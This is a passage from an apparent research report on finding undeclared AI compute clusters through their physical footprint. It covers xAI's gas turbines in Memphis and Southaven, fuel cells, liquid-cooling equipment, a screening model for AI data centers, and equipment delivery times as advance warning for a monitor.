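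The nearest existing substation could supply only 8 MW. That month VoltaGrid began bringing in mobile gas generators, and the first group of GPUs was running by early September, about four months after work on the site began. xAI also built a gas main to feed its turbines, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*.

Local people noticed the turbines first, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents groups that oppose the project. On August 1, 2024, SELC asked the county health department for any permits covering the site, and the department had none. County officials maintained that temporary turbines did not need permits. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. By then it had been running turbines for six months, as many as 35 of them, according to *Musk’s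 xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025).

SELC counted 35 turbines in an aerial photograph taken on March 31, 2025. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running, so SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 in use. In June SELC gave notice of a lawsuit, and xAI removed the turbines that its application did not cover. The county approved the other 15 on July 2.

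xAI bought about $430 million worth of batteries from Tesla to use alongside the turbines, and had 324 MW of batteries in place by May 2025. By then the local utility was supplying 150 MW, with another 150 MW due in the autumn.

### The move to Southaven

The temporary turbines left Memphis at about the time that similar machines began appearing in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, an SELC attorney told Scientific American. Southaven supplies xAI's second data center, Colossus 2. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* also gives the state's later counts of the fleet:

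| Date | Site | Gas turbines | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 31, 2025 | Memphis | 35 | Aerial photograph |
| October 19, 2025 | Memphis | 12 | Satellite image |
| October 31, 2025 | Southaven | 18 | Aerial photograph |
| January 3, 2026 | Southaven | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| May 2026 | Southaven | 46 | State regulator |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | State regulator |

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), from the civil rights organisation's lawsuit against xAI, includes the company's correspondence with the regulator. On July 25, 2025, an xAI executive told the regulator about the plan. Four days later the regulator replied that turbines on trailers needed no air permit as long as each stayed for less than 12 months. Three turbines were on site by August 1. In September xAI's consultants described a fleet of 18 turbines by model, with a total output of 400.5 MW.

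SELC dates the first public sign of the plant to November, when neighbours complained about the noise. The regulator therefore knew about the plant more than three months before the public did, even though it had issued no permit. A monitor with access to the regulator's e-mails would have learned the number and models of the turbines, in most cases before the turbines arrived.

The plant's capacity was still uncertain even with a list of the turbine models. The NAACP puts the total capacity of the 27 turbines at 495 MW or more, but they would produce about 680 MW at the higher ratings that Thomas gives for the two main models. The difference is nearly as large as the IT load of the reference cluster.

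The legal dispute is still going on. In January 2026 the EPA said that temporary turbines may need permits, and in March the state approved 41 permanent ones. The NAACP sued in April over the temporary fleet, and the Justice Department then intervened on xAI's side. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. Other governments may see their largest clusters the same way and be reluctant to help a foreign monitor count the turbines.

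On July 30 the state let 13 turbines stay until the end of the year, past their 12-month limit. On October 30 a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). If that ruling stands, it will be harder to run a plant like Southaven without the kind of permit that Cleanview's researchers rely on.

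### Announcements and satellite images

The October 2025 count of 12 turbines comes from FAS, which concluded that xAI was keeping to its permit for 15. That was a reasonable reading of the Memphis image, but less than two weeks later 18 turbines without permits stood in Southaven. Anyone who checks only one site can mistake the relocation of turbines for a reduction in their number. FAS also describes the original 35 turbines as exceeding a 2024 permit for 15 temporary ones, but the county's answer to SELC and Wittenberg's report both indicate that xAI had no permit at the time.

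FAS estimated the site's grid connection more accurately. One new substation in Memphis looked about the same size as another that the utility had labelled 150 MW, so FAS inferred that both had the same capacity. The utility's announcement also gave the capacity as 150 MW.

Its main comparison of announcements with activity at the site is for a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel seems to have been nearly finished only around August. Khazna originally promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

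Khazna's announcements ran ahead of its construction, whereas xAI's fleet grew well beyond the 27 turbines the company acknowledged in January 2026. A monitor looking for undeclared clusters would worry more about undercounts like xAI's. Commercial surveys can also fall behind. Thomas put the combined capacity of the two Colossus sites at 1,498 MW in mid-2026, but by July Southaven alone had about 1,775 MW.

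### Small units compared with large turbines

Small generating units come from more makers than heavy-duty turbines do, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Five companies supply 94% of the equipment that Cleanview could identify: Caterpillar (33%), GE Vernova (32%), Bloom (14%), INNIO Jenbacher (11%) and ProEnergy (4%). These figures reflect only the choices of American developers who filed permits. Other makers of large gas engines include Norway's Bergen Engines, Finland's Wärtsilä and several Chinese firms.

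The bigger difficulty is that the maker may not know who has the machine now. Fermi America, a Texas developer, bought six unused Siemens turbines that a gas export company had ordered for another project. They are rated at 478 MW in total, nearly enough for two reference clusters, but anyone checking the original order would have linked them to a gas terminal. Fermi also bought three old gas turbines from an industrial site in New Jersey. ProEnergy takes engines of a type used in Boeing 747s, originally from airlines, and overhauls them to build 50 MW units.

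Rental fleets create a similar gap in the maker's records, since a rental company may buy turbines before it has a customer for them. At 25 MW each, the 350 or more TM2500s that GE has shipped could power about 35 reference clusters, though most are presumably in use elsewhere. But a rental company will usually know where its turbines are, because it wants them back and often operates them for the customer. A monitor would therefore learn more from the rental company's records than from the maker's.

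More machines also mean more chances for someone to notice. Suppose that each delivery has a 2% chance of attracting attention, independently of the others (the 2% is made up):

three large turbines: 1 − 0.98³ = 6%

125 gas engines: 1 − 0.98¹²⁵ = 92%

The true gap is smaller because the deliveries are not independent. If the first ten engines arrive at what looks like an ordinary factory, the eleventh is unlikely to raise suspicion. But a site running 125 engines continuously would need about 550 services a year if each engine needed one every 2,000 hours. The owner could train its own mechanics, but they would still need a steady supply of parts.

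Gas supply is harder to misdescribe than equipment. If the generators turn 35% of the gas's energy into electricity, the reference cluster needs:

250 MW ÷ 0.35 = about 714 MW of gas

That is roughly what 300,000 American homes use on average. A buyer can give a false address when ordering a turbine, but a gas pipeline has to end at or near the place that burns the gas. The pipeline company would know how much gas flows through it, but not what the electricity is for. Large turbines also need gas, but the most efficient large plants need about a third less for the same power.

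Exhaust is another sign to look for. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At the same rate, 250 MW of turbines would emit about 860 tons, more than three times the level at which federal rules treat a plant as a major source. Detecting these emissions from space is less promising. A study that SELC mentions used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after xAI arrived in Memphis. A change that small would probably not lead anyone to a site they did not already suspect.

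A plant with trailer-mounted turbines is still easy to notice. At Southaven, xAI laid concrete pads and installed gas lines, water lines and at least ten transformers between the rows of turbines. Some of the exhaust stacks are as tall as a three-story building.

### Why fuel cells are different

An order for the reference cluster would be a large event for Bloom:

328 MW ÷ 1,000 MW a year = 33% of its yearly output

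Even if Bloom doubles its output as planned, the cluster's fuel cells would be 16% of it. Turbines for the same cluster would be only 1.25% of GE Vernova's output. FuelCell Energy and Doosan also make fuel cells for power plants, but on a smaller scale, so a monitor could ask a few companies about every order above about 50 MW.

The maker also stays involved after installation. Nebius's ten-year agreement with Bloom includes up to $2.6 billion in service fees. The companies have not disclosed the site, but Bloom will have to know it before it can install anything. Thomas thinks it is probably Nebius's data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where plans for gas engines had run into permit trouble.

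As with transformers, the maker may sell to a utility rather than directly to the data center. American Electric Power exercised a $2.65 billion option to buy Bloom fuel cells in January 2026. Thomas believes the fuel cells are for a data center campus in Wyoming, but the companies have not confirmed this. A monitor would have to ask both Bloom and the utility.

Emissions are much less useful for detecting clusters that run on fuel cells. Bloom's cells emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which would cut the reference cluster's emissions from 860 tons a year to about 70. The gas supply would still be evidence, unless the owner uses hydrogen.

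### Where coverage is thin

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and public records are incomplete even there. A 2025 law in Ohio lets the state approve on-site power plants within 45 days, without public notice or a hearing.

Ordinary demand also varies widely by region. Oil and gas fields use many engines and small turbines, so another hundred would attract less attention there than in a region without that industry. The gas is nearby too, so the pipeline might be short.

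A site could also do without gas. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network would be the cheapest of the options they model in 85% of US locations, once they count the value of starting sooner. Cleanview found in February that almost no developers planned to build renewables in the short term, so the case is still mostly theoretical. Such a site would have no gas engines, gas contract or exhaust. But even in a sunny region, supplying 250 MW around the clock would take at least 1,000 MW of panels, which would cover roughly 20 square kilometres and be visible in satellite images. Sixteen hours of storage would add 4,000 MWh of batteries, or about 800 of the containers in Newkirk and colleagues' model. That is over 8% of the battery storage Tesla delivered in 2025.

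## Liquid cooling plant

Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat inside the racks, whether it comes from turbines, fuel cells or the grid. Dense AI racks need liquid to carry that heat away, while most ordinary servers use air. A large purchase of liquid cooling equipment is therefore much more direct evidence of computing than a purchase of transformers or generators.

### Why air stops being practical

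One equation sets how much fluid a cooling system has to move:

heat flow = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by 1 °C, which for water is about 4,186 joules. If the water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the racks, each megawatt of heat needs:

1,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) = about 24 kg of water a second

The reference cluster's 200 MW would need nearly 5 tonnes of water a second, although the pumps recirculate the same water. Real equipment has some margin. A new Trane CDU removes 2 MW of heat with a flow of up to 3,750 litres a minute, according to ServerNews' *Trane выпустила LiquidStack 2.X CDU для ИИ ЦОД* (2026). At that maximum flow, about 31 kg a second per megawatt, the water would warm by less than 8 °C.

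A kilogram of air absorbs only about a quarter as much heat as a kilogram of water, and air is over 800 times less dense. A cubic metre of water can therefore carry about 3,500 times as much heat for the same temperature rise. The table shows how fast air would have to blow through the front of a rack with an area of 1.2 square metres, if the air warmed by 15 °C:

| Rack | Power | Air needed per second | Air speed |
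| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 0.6 m³ | 2 km/h |
| Four air-cooled H100 servers | 40 kW | 2.2 m³ | 7 km/h |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 120 kW | 6.6 m³ | 20 km/h |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | 190 to 230 kW | 11 to 13 m³ | 32 to 38 km/h |
| Planned future racks | 600 kW | 33 m³ | 100 km/h |

The figure for ordinary servers is the midpoint of the 5 to 15 kW range in MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Thermal Management Market*, and the 600 kW figure is from Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*.

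Fans could produce a 20 km/h wind, but they would use a lot of power, because fan power rises with roughly the cube of the airflow. Moving three times as much air through the same rack takes about 27 times the power. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026) describes AI racks as exceeding the practical limits of air cooling but gives no threshold. A reasonable estimate is about 40 to 50 kW per rack, since NVIDIA's air-cooled H100 systems reached about 40 kW and its 120 kW racks use liquid.

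### Cold plates, hoses and CDUs

The parts closest to the chips are the most specific to computing. A cold plate has to fit a particular chip and circuit board, so an order for cold plates could reveal the type of chip, which orders for power equipment do not, and roughly how many chips the buyer expects. The reference cluster would need about 105,000 cold plates if each GB200-generation chip had its own, or half as many if each plate covered two.

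Cold plate makers often do not know where their plates will end up, because server assemblers usually fit them at the factory and they reach the data center inside finished racks. A monitor would have to ask the assembler for the address, and the assembler could just as easily report the chips themselves.

Manifolds are the pipes that distribute coolant to the servers in a rack, and hoses with quick-release couplings connect them to the servers. *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts* (Stevens, 2026) reports that liquid cooling is spreading from the processors to nearly every component in a rack, which increases the number of connections. But Danfoss, which makes hoses and couplings, has its distributors keep a minimum stock for rush orders and makes more than its customers forecast. A buyer could therefore get these parts without placing an order that the manufacturer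 would notice.

CDUs are probably the most useful cooling equipment to track. They are specific to liquid-cooled computing, and the supplier usually has to know how much heat they will remove and where to deliver them. They are also getting larger, so there are fewer to trace. The reference cluster would need 25 of the 8 MW units described in EconoTimes' *Dell’Oro Projects Data-Center Liquid-Cooling Sales Near $30 Billion by 2030* (2026).

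A CDU order can come before the owner has chosen any chips. *Trane launches LiquidStack CDU 2.X for AI data centres* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Trane designed its new model to work with several makers' chips because operators often have to choose their cooling first. A CDU order could therefore give earlier warning than a cold plate order, but it would reveal less about the cluster's computing performance.

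The supplier may also stay in contact after delivery. Coolant needs treatment and testing because dirt or corrosion can block the fine channels in a cold plate. Ecolab, a water treatment company, bought the CDU maker CoolIT in July 2026 and sells cooling as a continuing service. Under such a contract, its staff would know where the equipment was. But a secretive owner could test its own coolant, which is much easier than servicing a large turbine without outside help.

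### Pumps, chillers and cooling towers

Most of the equipment outside the CDUs is also common in other industries. Grundfos and Xylem sell pumps for water supply, heating and factories, and Alfa Laval sells heat exchangers for ships and food plants. The parts inside a CDU are fairly ordinary too. Danfoss sells heat exchangers, motor drives, sensors and controllers for CDUs, so a company with competent engineers could buy the parts and build its own CDU.

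Trane, Johnson Controls, Carrier and Daikin are among the main makers of large chillers. Barclays estimates that data centers account for about 10% of Trane's sales and slightly more of Johnson Controls', according to Particle News' *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Hot-Water Cooling Rattles Data-Center HVAC Stocks*. These are shares of total sales, so data centers may account for a larger share of large-chiller sales.

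Cooling towers, which power stations and chemical plants also use, release heat by evaporating some of the water. A tower can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, but it needs a constant supply of fresh water. A monitor can therefore check water supply records too, although an owner can avoid this water use by installing dry coolers.

| Equipment | Examples of makers | Other buyers | What an order could reveal |
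| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold plates | Boyd, CoolIT, Motivair | Scientific computing centers | Chip type and approximate number |
| Hoses and couplings | Danfoss | Many industries | Little, if a distributor has them in stock |
| CDUs | Vertiv, CoolIT, nVent, Boyd | Scientific computing centers, some clouds | Cooling capacity and usually a delivery address |
| Pumps and heat exchangers | Grundfos, Xylem, Alfa Laval | Almost every industry | Little |
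| Chillers | Trane, Johnson Controls, Carrier, Daikin | Offices, hospitals, factories | A large source of heat |
| Cooling towers | SPX, Baltimore Aircoil, EVAPCO | Power stations, factories | A large source of heat and a need for water |

### A crowded market with large new owners

Vertiv leads the liquid cooling market, and Dell'Oro Group also lists CoolIT, nVent and Boyd as having strong shares. Those shares depend heavily on what counts as liquid cooling. When the electrical company Eaton agreed to buy Boyd's thermal business for $9.5 billion, that business was forecast to sell $1.5 billion of liquid cooling in 2026, according to *The race to own liquid cooling for data centres* (Patel, 2026). That would be about an eighth of the $12 billion that Dell'Oro now expects all makers to earn in 2026. In January, Dell'Oro used a narrower definition and put the whole 2025 market at close to $3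 billion. Boyd's share would be much larger by that measure.

The reference cluster would be a noticeable customer. Assuming its cold plates, CDUs and pipes cost $500,000 per megawatt, they would total $100 million, or 0.8% of the $12 billion market. Its main transformers would be a far smaller share of the transformer market. An order of this size might also matter to the supplier's shareholders. Patel mentions that Munters, a Swedish company, won a record order of about $183 million in late 2025 for a data center's chillers, CDUs and air handlers. A listed company may announce such an order, though it need not name the customer.

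New firms have entered the market quickly. Aaon, an American air-conditioning maker, rapidly gained market share by customising equipment for a few very large cloud companies. *Ecolab completes USD $4.75 billion CoolIT takeover* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that CoolIT's sales more than doubled in the first half of 2026. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, has published a specification for a 2 MW CDU, which should make entry even easier. A government could use the same specification to have CDUs built in its own factories.

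Large companies are buying liquid cooling specialists. Schneider Electric acquired a controlling stake in Motivair in 2024, Daikin bought Chilldyne in 2025, and Trane completed its purchase of LiquidStack in March 2026. Patel expects these deals to leave fewer large suppliers selling complete systems.

Fewer, larger suppliers could help a monitor considerably. Eaton and Schneider Electric both make switchgear and UPS units, so either company might now have records of power equipment and CDUs going to the same address. With separate suppliers, a monitor would have to obtain both sets of records and match them. But a careful owner could still buy from separate suppliers, including small entrants.

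### A model that looks for AI data centers

Xie and Suh, two researchers at Tsinghua University, developed a way to identify AI data centers by their physical characteristics. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) apply it to a list of 9,946 data centers worldwide to estimate greenhouse gas emissions. They compiled the list from public sources, including the websites of operators, governments and utilities.

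The training data are limited. A review of 2,280 records about 451 possible AI facilities found 181 with good evidence of AI hardware, AI workloads or a building designed for AI. The model learns from these known positives and a large group of other data centers, which are left unlabelled because a lack of public evidence does not show that a site has no AI chips.

It uses boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no splits, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. The inputs are power capacity, rack density, type of cooling, whether the site uses liquid, size and power usage effectiveness (the ratio of facility load to IT load). The researchers then turned the most useful combinations into simple threshold rules. They tested each rule on companies that they had left out of the training data, using this measure:

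enrichment = share of selected sites with AI evidence ÷ share of all test sites with AI evidence

In a made-up example, 1.8% of the test sites have evidence of AI, as do 18% of the sites that meet a rule. The enrichment is 10, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12. The rule would therefore be useful for choosing sites to examine, even though 82% of the selected sites would have no evidence of AI.

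Xie and colleagues call their model an "evidence-enrichment screen rather than a deterministic AI/non-AI classifier". They do not give an accuracy score, and an ordinary one would be hard to calculate without any confirmed non-AI sites. They refer readers to Xie and Suh's earlier paper for validation. For borderline sites, they varied the evidence 5,000 times and counted how often each site still qualified as AI. They warn that the resulting weight is not a fully calibrated probability.

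The method identifies 391 AI-oriented facilities by 2030, which make up 4% of sites but 29% of power capacity. This fits the idea that size and cooling help separate AI sites from others, but the result is partly circular because power capacity is one of the inputs. The published results also do not show how much the cooling data add to the other inputs.

The model would work less well on undeclared clusters because it relies on what operators disclose. This may already affect the estimate for China, where Xie and colleagues project 2.5 GW of AI capacity in 2030, out of 48.5 GW worldwide. The 1.12 million leading chips that Epoch AI attributes to China would already need about 1.7 to 2.1 GW if each drew as much power as the chips at Colossus or Abilene. Unless China adds very little by 2030, the model's list of sites is probably missing some there. Purchase records could supply some of the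 missing inputs, since a CDU order would show that an undisclosed site used liquid cooling.

### False alarms

Scientific supercomputers used CDUs before AI companies began buying them in large numbers. These machines have dense racks and steady loads, and many contain the same GPUs as AI clusters. However, the reference cluster should be hard to confuse with one because it is so much larger. Aurora, one of the largest American scientific machines, draws about 39 MW, or a fifth of the cluster's IT load. A 10 MW site in a divided cluster would be much easier to mistake for a scientific supercomputer, or to pass off as one.

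MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market* also lists cryptocurrency miners as buyers. Most mines cool their machines with fans, but some run water through them or submerge them in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The American mines that Koopmanschap and Barten count average 75 MW each, so size alone will not rule out a mine as the buyer. A detailed order might rule one out, because cold plates for mining machines do not fit GPUs.

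Ordinary cloud computing may become the biggest source of false alarms. Dell'Oro Group expects general cloud servers to begin using liquid cooling in 2027, and expects liquid to cool the large majority of computing capacity added in 2030. Suppose 90% of undeclared clusters buy CDUs. If 10% of other large data centers also buy them, a CDU purchase multiplies the odds that a large data center is an undeclared cluster by nine. If 60% do, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. CDU orders would still help distinguish data centers from steelworks, but they would be much less useful for distinguishing AI clusters from ordinary cloud data centers.

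### Clusters that the search would miss

Air can also cool AI servers. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists air cooling, chilled water and liquid cooling among the methods AI data centers use. An owner could buy air-cooled servers with eight GPUs each and spread them over more racks. At 40 kW per rack, the reference cluster would need 5,000 racks, compared with about 1,700 at 120 kW. The air-cooled cluster would need no cold plates or CDUs, and its cooling order would look like one for an ordinary large data center.

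With air cooling, the owner would need a larger building, more fans and longer cables between the chips, and could not use NVIDIA's densest racks, which link 72 GPUs closely together. The loss of performance would matter to someone training a large model, but an owner with enough floor space might accept it to stay out of the records of companies that make coolant distribution units (CDUs). Some liquid-cooled racks release their heat into the room's air. They still need a pump and cold plates but no connection to the building's water, so they can go into an older data center.

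Cooling equipment cannot show whether a cluster trains models or serves them to users. Both jobs can run on the same racks and turn the same electricity into heat, and Xie and colleagues' definition of an AI site covers both. Telling them apart requires measurements from a running site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), for example, looks for the repeating pattern that training produces in a site's power use, and tests its method on simulated data.

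### Cooling with warm water

The case for watching chiller orders weakened in January 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Vera Rubin at the CES trade show, "With 45 degrees C, no water chillers are necessary for data centers," as quoted in Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*. The next day, shares in Johnson Controls fell 6.2% and those in Modine, another cooling company, fell 7.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO’s CES Talk* (2026).

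Investors may have overreacted. Huang also said that Vera Rubin takes in water at the same temperature as the previous generation, Grace Blackwell. Abilene uses Grace Blackwell chips, yet its developers installed chillers beside the first building. Builders have therefore installed chillers even for chips that can run without them.

Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) disputes Huang's broader claim. Chillers are still useful in hot weather and for equipment, such as batteries, that needs cooler conditions than the chips do. They also protect an owner who has not yet chosen the chips, or a landlord whose next tenant may bring servers that need colder water.

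The chiller makers seem to be preparing for either outcome. Johnson Controls invested in Accelsius, a liquid cooling company, in October 2025, three months before Huang's speech. Trane still sells chillers, but the CDU it launched in October 2026 accepts water at up to 45 °C. CoolIT's newest model is also built for coolant at up to 45 °C, according to ServerNews' *CoolIT и Ecolab представили 3-МВт CDU с системой мониторинга теплоносителя* (2026).

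Suppose that the reference cluster is in a cool place and its chips accept warm water, but that 10% of its heat still goes into the air of the halls. Chillers would then have to handle only 20 MW:

20 ÷ 3.5 = about 6 chillers, instead of 57

A hospital or an office complex could plausibly order six. If the halls could use outside air, the cluster might need none.

The site would still need the rest of the cooling plant, including about 180 dry coolers if each released 1 MW of heat. They might have to be larger than in a plant with chillers, because a dry cooler releases less heat when the water is only slightly warmer than the air. If the water has to leave the cooler at 41 °C on a 35 °C day, it is only 6 °C warmer than the air when it leaves. An order for dry coolers would be weak evidence, but a satellite image could show rows of them with their fans.

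A site beside the sea or a large river could avoid even dry coolers by passing its heat to the water through heat exchangers. It would then need intake pipes, which might require a permit, and a satellite with a thermal camera might detect the warm discharge. Warm-water cooling makes chiller orders less useful as evidence, but a site with dense racks would still need cold plates and CDUs, the equipment that points most directly to computing.

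## Delivery times as advance warning

A monitor would want to learn of an undeclared cluster before it trains anything. After a training run ends, the owner can copy the finished model to another site, and an inspection would come too late. Long delivery times should help, because they force the owner to order some equipment years before the cluster can run. The measure that matters is:

warning time = (date of first operation − date of order) − delay before anyone outside learns of the order

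Suppose the owner orders main transformers 33 months before the first run. The warning time is at least 32 months if the manufacturer reports the order within a month, but only five months if outsiders first learn of it when a carrier applies for a heavy-haul permit five months before the run.

### Current delivery times

| Equipment | Delivery time | Region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers above 100 MVA | Over 24 months, and 3 to 6 years in some cases | Europe and North America |
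| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks (29 months) | United States |
| Step-up transformers for power stations, average | 144 weeks (33 months) | United States |
| Transformers above 20 MVA | Over 12 months | Europe and North America |
| High-voltage breakers | 2 to 3 years | Europe and North America |
| Small ground-mounted transformers | About 75 weeks (17 months) | United States |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 24 to 32 weeks | No regional figures |
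| 765 kV transformer from JSHP | About 12 months | China to the United States |

The two American averages come from a mid-2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which Power Magazine quotes. The 75-week wait for small transformers comes from Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. That wait has probably shortened since, because Power Magazine reports that smaller units have become easier to get. The other figures come from Power Peak Digest's account of Rystad Energy's 2026 research.

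Other sources broadly agree about the longest waits. The IEA's 2025 survey found that large power transformers took up to four years. Hitachi Energy's chief executive told S&P Global in January 2026 that the company's waiting times were still up to 40 months. In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported that an order could take more than three years.

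The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Rystad Energy found that delivery times had largely stopped growing by 2026 and thinks they could ease from their peak within a year as new factories open, but it warns buyers against assuming that the worst is over. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, Trapnell (2026) reports that Dvorkin, whose study with Yao projected a large American shortage by 2030, expects supply to start falling well behind demand as early as 2027. A monitor therefore cannot assume that today's waits will last.

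### From site choice to first run

The timeline below is for a reference cluster on a new site in the United States. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives about two years to build a data center. The delivery times for cooling equipment and chips are assumptions, as are the two months for specifying the transformers and the four months for installing and testing everything. The timeline places each order as late as possible without delaying the first run.

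| Month | Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Owner chooses the site | |
| 2 | Owner orders main transformers and high-voltage breakers | 29 months for the transformers |
| 11 | Construction starts | 24 months |
| 14 | Owner orders small transformers | 17 months |
| 19 | Owner orders chillers and CDUs | 12 months |
| 22 | Owner orders chips | 9 months |
| 24 | Owner orders medium-voltage switchgear | 7 months |
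| 31 | Last equipment arrives | 4 months to install and test |
| 35 | First run | |

The main transformers and the breakers are ordered first, and whichever arrives last sets the finish date. If the breakers took three years, they would arrive in month 38 and the first run would slip to month 42. A site that relied on new heavy-duty turbines could wait longer, since GE Vernova is already taking reservations for 2031.

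The transformer order comes nine months before construction starts, so a monitor who learned of it promptly would know of the project well before a satellite could photograph any construction. But the order would show only that someone was planning something large. The CDU order, which points to computing, comes 16 months before the first run. By then construction has been under way for eight months, and a satellite could already have photographed the site. The CDU order would still help identify what the building is for.

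Data center projects often run late. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of equipment and skilled workers threaten the schedules of even the biggest technology companies. Delays give the monitor more time, but the monitor can't rely on them.

### Queue time and manufacturing time

Most of the wait for a transformer is time in the factory's queue, which depends only on how many other orders the factory has accepted. Urgency does not shorten the time needed to design the transformer, wind and dry its coils, and test the finished unit.

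S&P Global notes that when demand was weak, buyers could get transformers in a matter of months. If the 2021 average of 50 weeks was nearly all design and manufacturing, then the queue accounts for the rest of today's average:

128 − 50 = 78 weeks, or about 61% of the wait

The true share may be higher, because there was probably some queue in 2021 too. JSHP delivered a very large transformer in about a year, which also suggests that the physical work takes a year at most.

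A manufacturer could let one buyer skip the queue without delaying the others much. An average plant produces 11.75 GVA a year, so a 78-week queue puts about 17.6 GVA of orders ahead of a new customer. The reference cluster's three transformers total 0.45 GVA, or two weeks' production. If the plant built them first, every other customer would wait about two weeks longer. Dvorkin told Newsweek that data center developers can already pay a premium for speed.

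Buyers can also shorten the physical part of the delivery time. Kaufmann Electric, a German substation builder, told pv magazine that it no longer designs a transformer for each project, because one design fits about 80% of them. An owner planning several secret sites could also reuse one design.

### Orders placed before there is a site

Buyers order earlier when they reserve production slots or sign framework agreements, but a monitor learns much less from the order date. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, told pv magazine that framework agreements specify a target volume instead of listing projects. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), long waits are forcing American utilities and developers to secure production slots further ahead, which leads to delays and cancellations. If one buyer cancels, the manufacturer can give the slot to another, so a monitor would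 have to keep checking who holds it.

Oil companies now also order turbines before they have a contract with a customer. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. At the time of the order, even a monitor with the complete order could not have learned that Microsoft would be the customer.

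The delay in the formula should therefore run until an outsider can connect the equipment to a site. If a utility reserved factory capacity five years ago but assigned three transformers to the cluster's substation only six months before delivery, the warning time is at most ten months: six until delivery and four for installation.

### Stocks, resale and priority orders

An owner who can get a transformer from stock avoids both the queue and the manufacturing time. Wood Mackenzie found that many American utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023. A government could do the same with large power transformers and decide years later to use three of them for a cluster. Resale can also shorten the wait, as when Fermi America bought turbines that a gas export company had ordered for another project.

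Governments can also intervene in the queue. On April 20, 2026, President Trump used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defense, to support makers of grid equipment. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) falls under Title III of the Act, which is about expanding production. The determination covers transformers, high-voltage breakers, substations and core steel, among other items, according to PolicyRisk. The Department of Energy can now offer support including grants, loans and purchase commitments, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers* explains that the president also waived the conditions Title III normally attaches to such support.

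None of this moves a particular order to the front of the queue. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that the determinations do not directly require companies to do anything, and ENR, a construction magazine, reports that the government did not name projects or funding. New factories would take years to shorten the queue. The White House's *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303* (2022) took a similar step for transformers under President Biden, and average waits were still about 120 weeks two years later.

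Title I of the Act would matter most for a secret cluster, because it lets the government require companies to fill certain orders before others. The April determination does not use Title I, but the government could still use it for a cluster it considered important to national defense. The manufacturer would know that it had received a priority order, but a foreign monitor probably would not, unless an agreement required the manufacturer or the government to report it. Purchases under Title III could also help a secret cluster indirectly, if the government bought transformers and later assigned them to a favoured site.

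### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will be about ten times the size of the reference cluster. The utility Entergy had to ask state regulators for permission to build power plants for it, so many of the dates are public:

| Date | Event | Where outsiders could see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 30, 2024 | Entergy applies to build three gas plants and a 500 kV line | Regulator's files |
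| December 4, 2024 | Louisiana announces Meta's project | Press release |
| December 20, 2024 | Land clearing begins | Satellite images |
| August 20, 2025 | Regulators approve the plants, 4 to 1 | Public meeting |
| October 19, 2025 | Foundations are under way | Satellite images |
| March 27, 2026 | Meta agrees to pay for seven more gas plants | Announcement |
| September 19, 2026 | Three buildings are complete | Satellite images |
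| December 1, 2026 | Earliest start of the main electricity contract | Testimony to regulators |
| End of 2028 | Two gas plants beside the campus are due | Regulator's files |
| End of 2029 | The third plant is due | Regulator's files |

The application date comes from a transcript by the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025), and the construction dates from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*.

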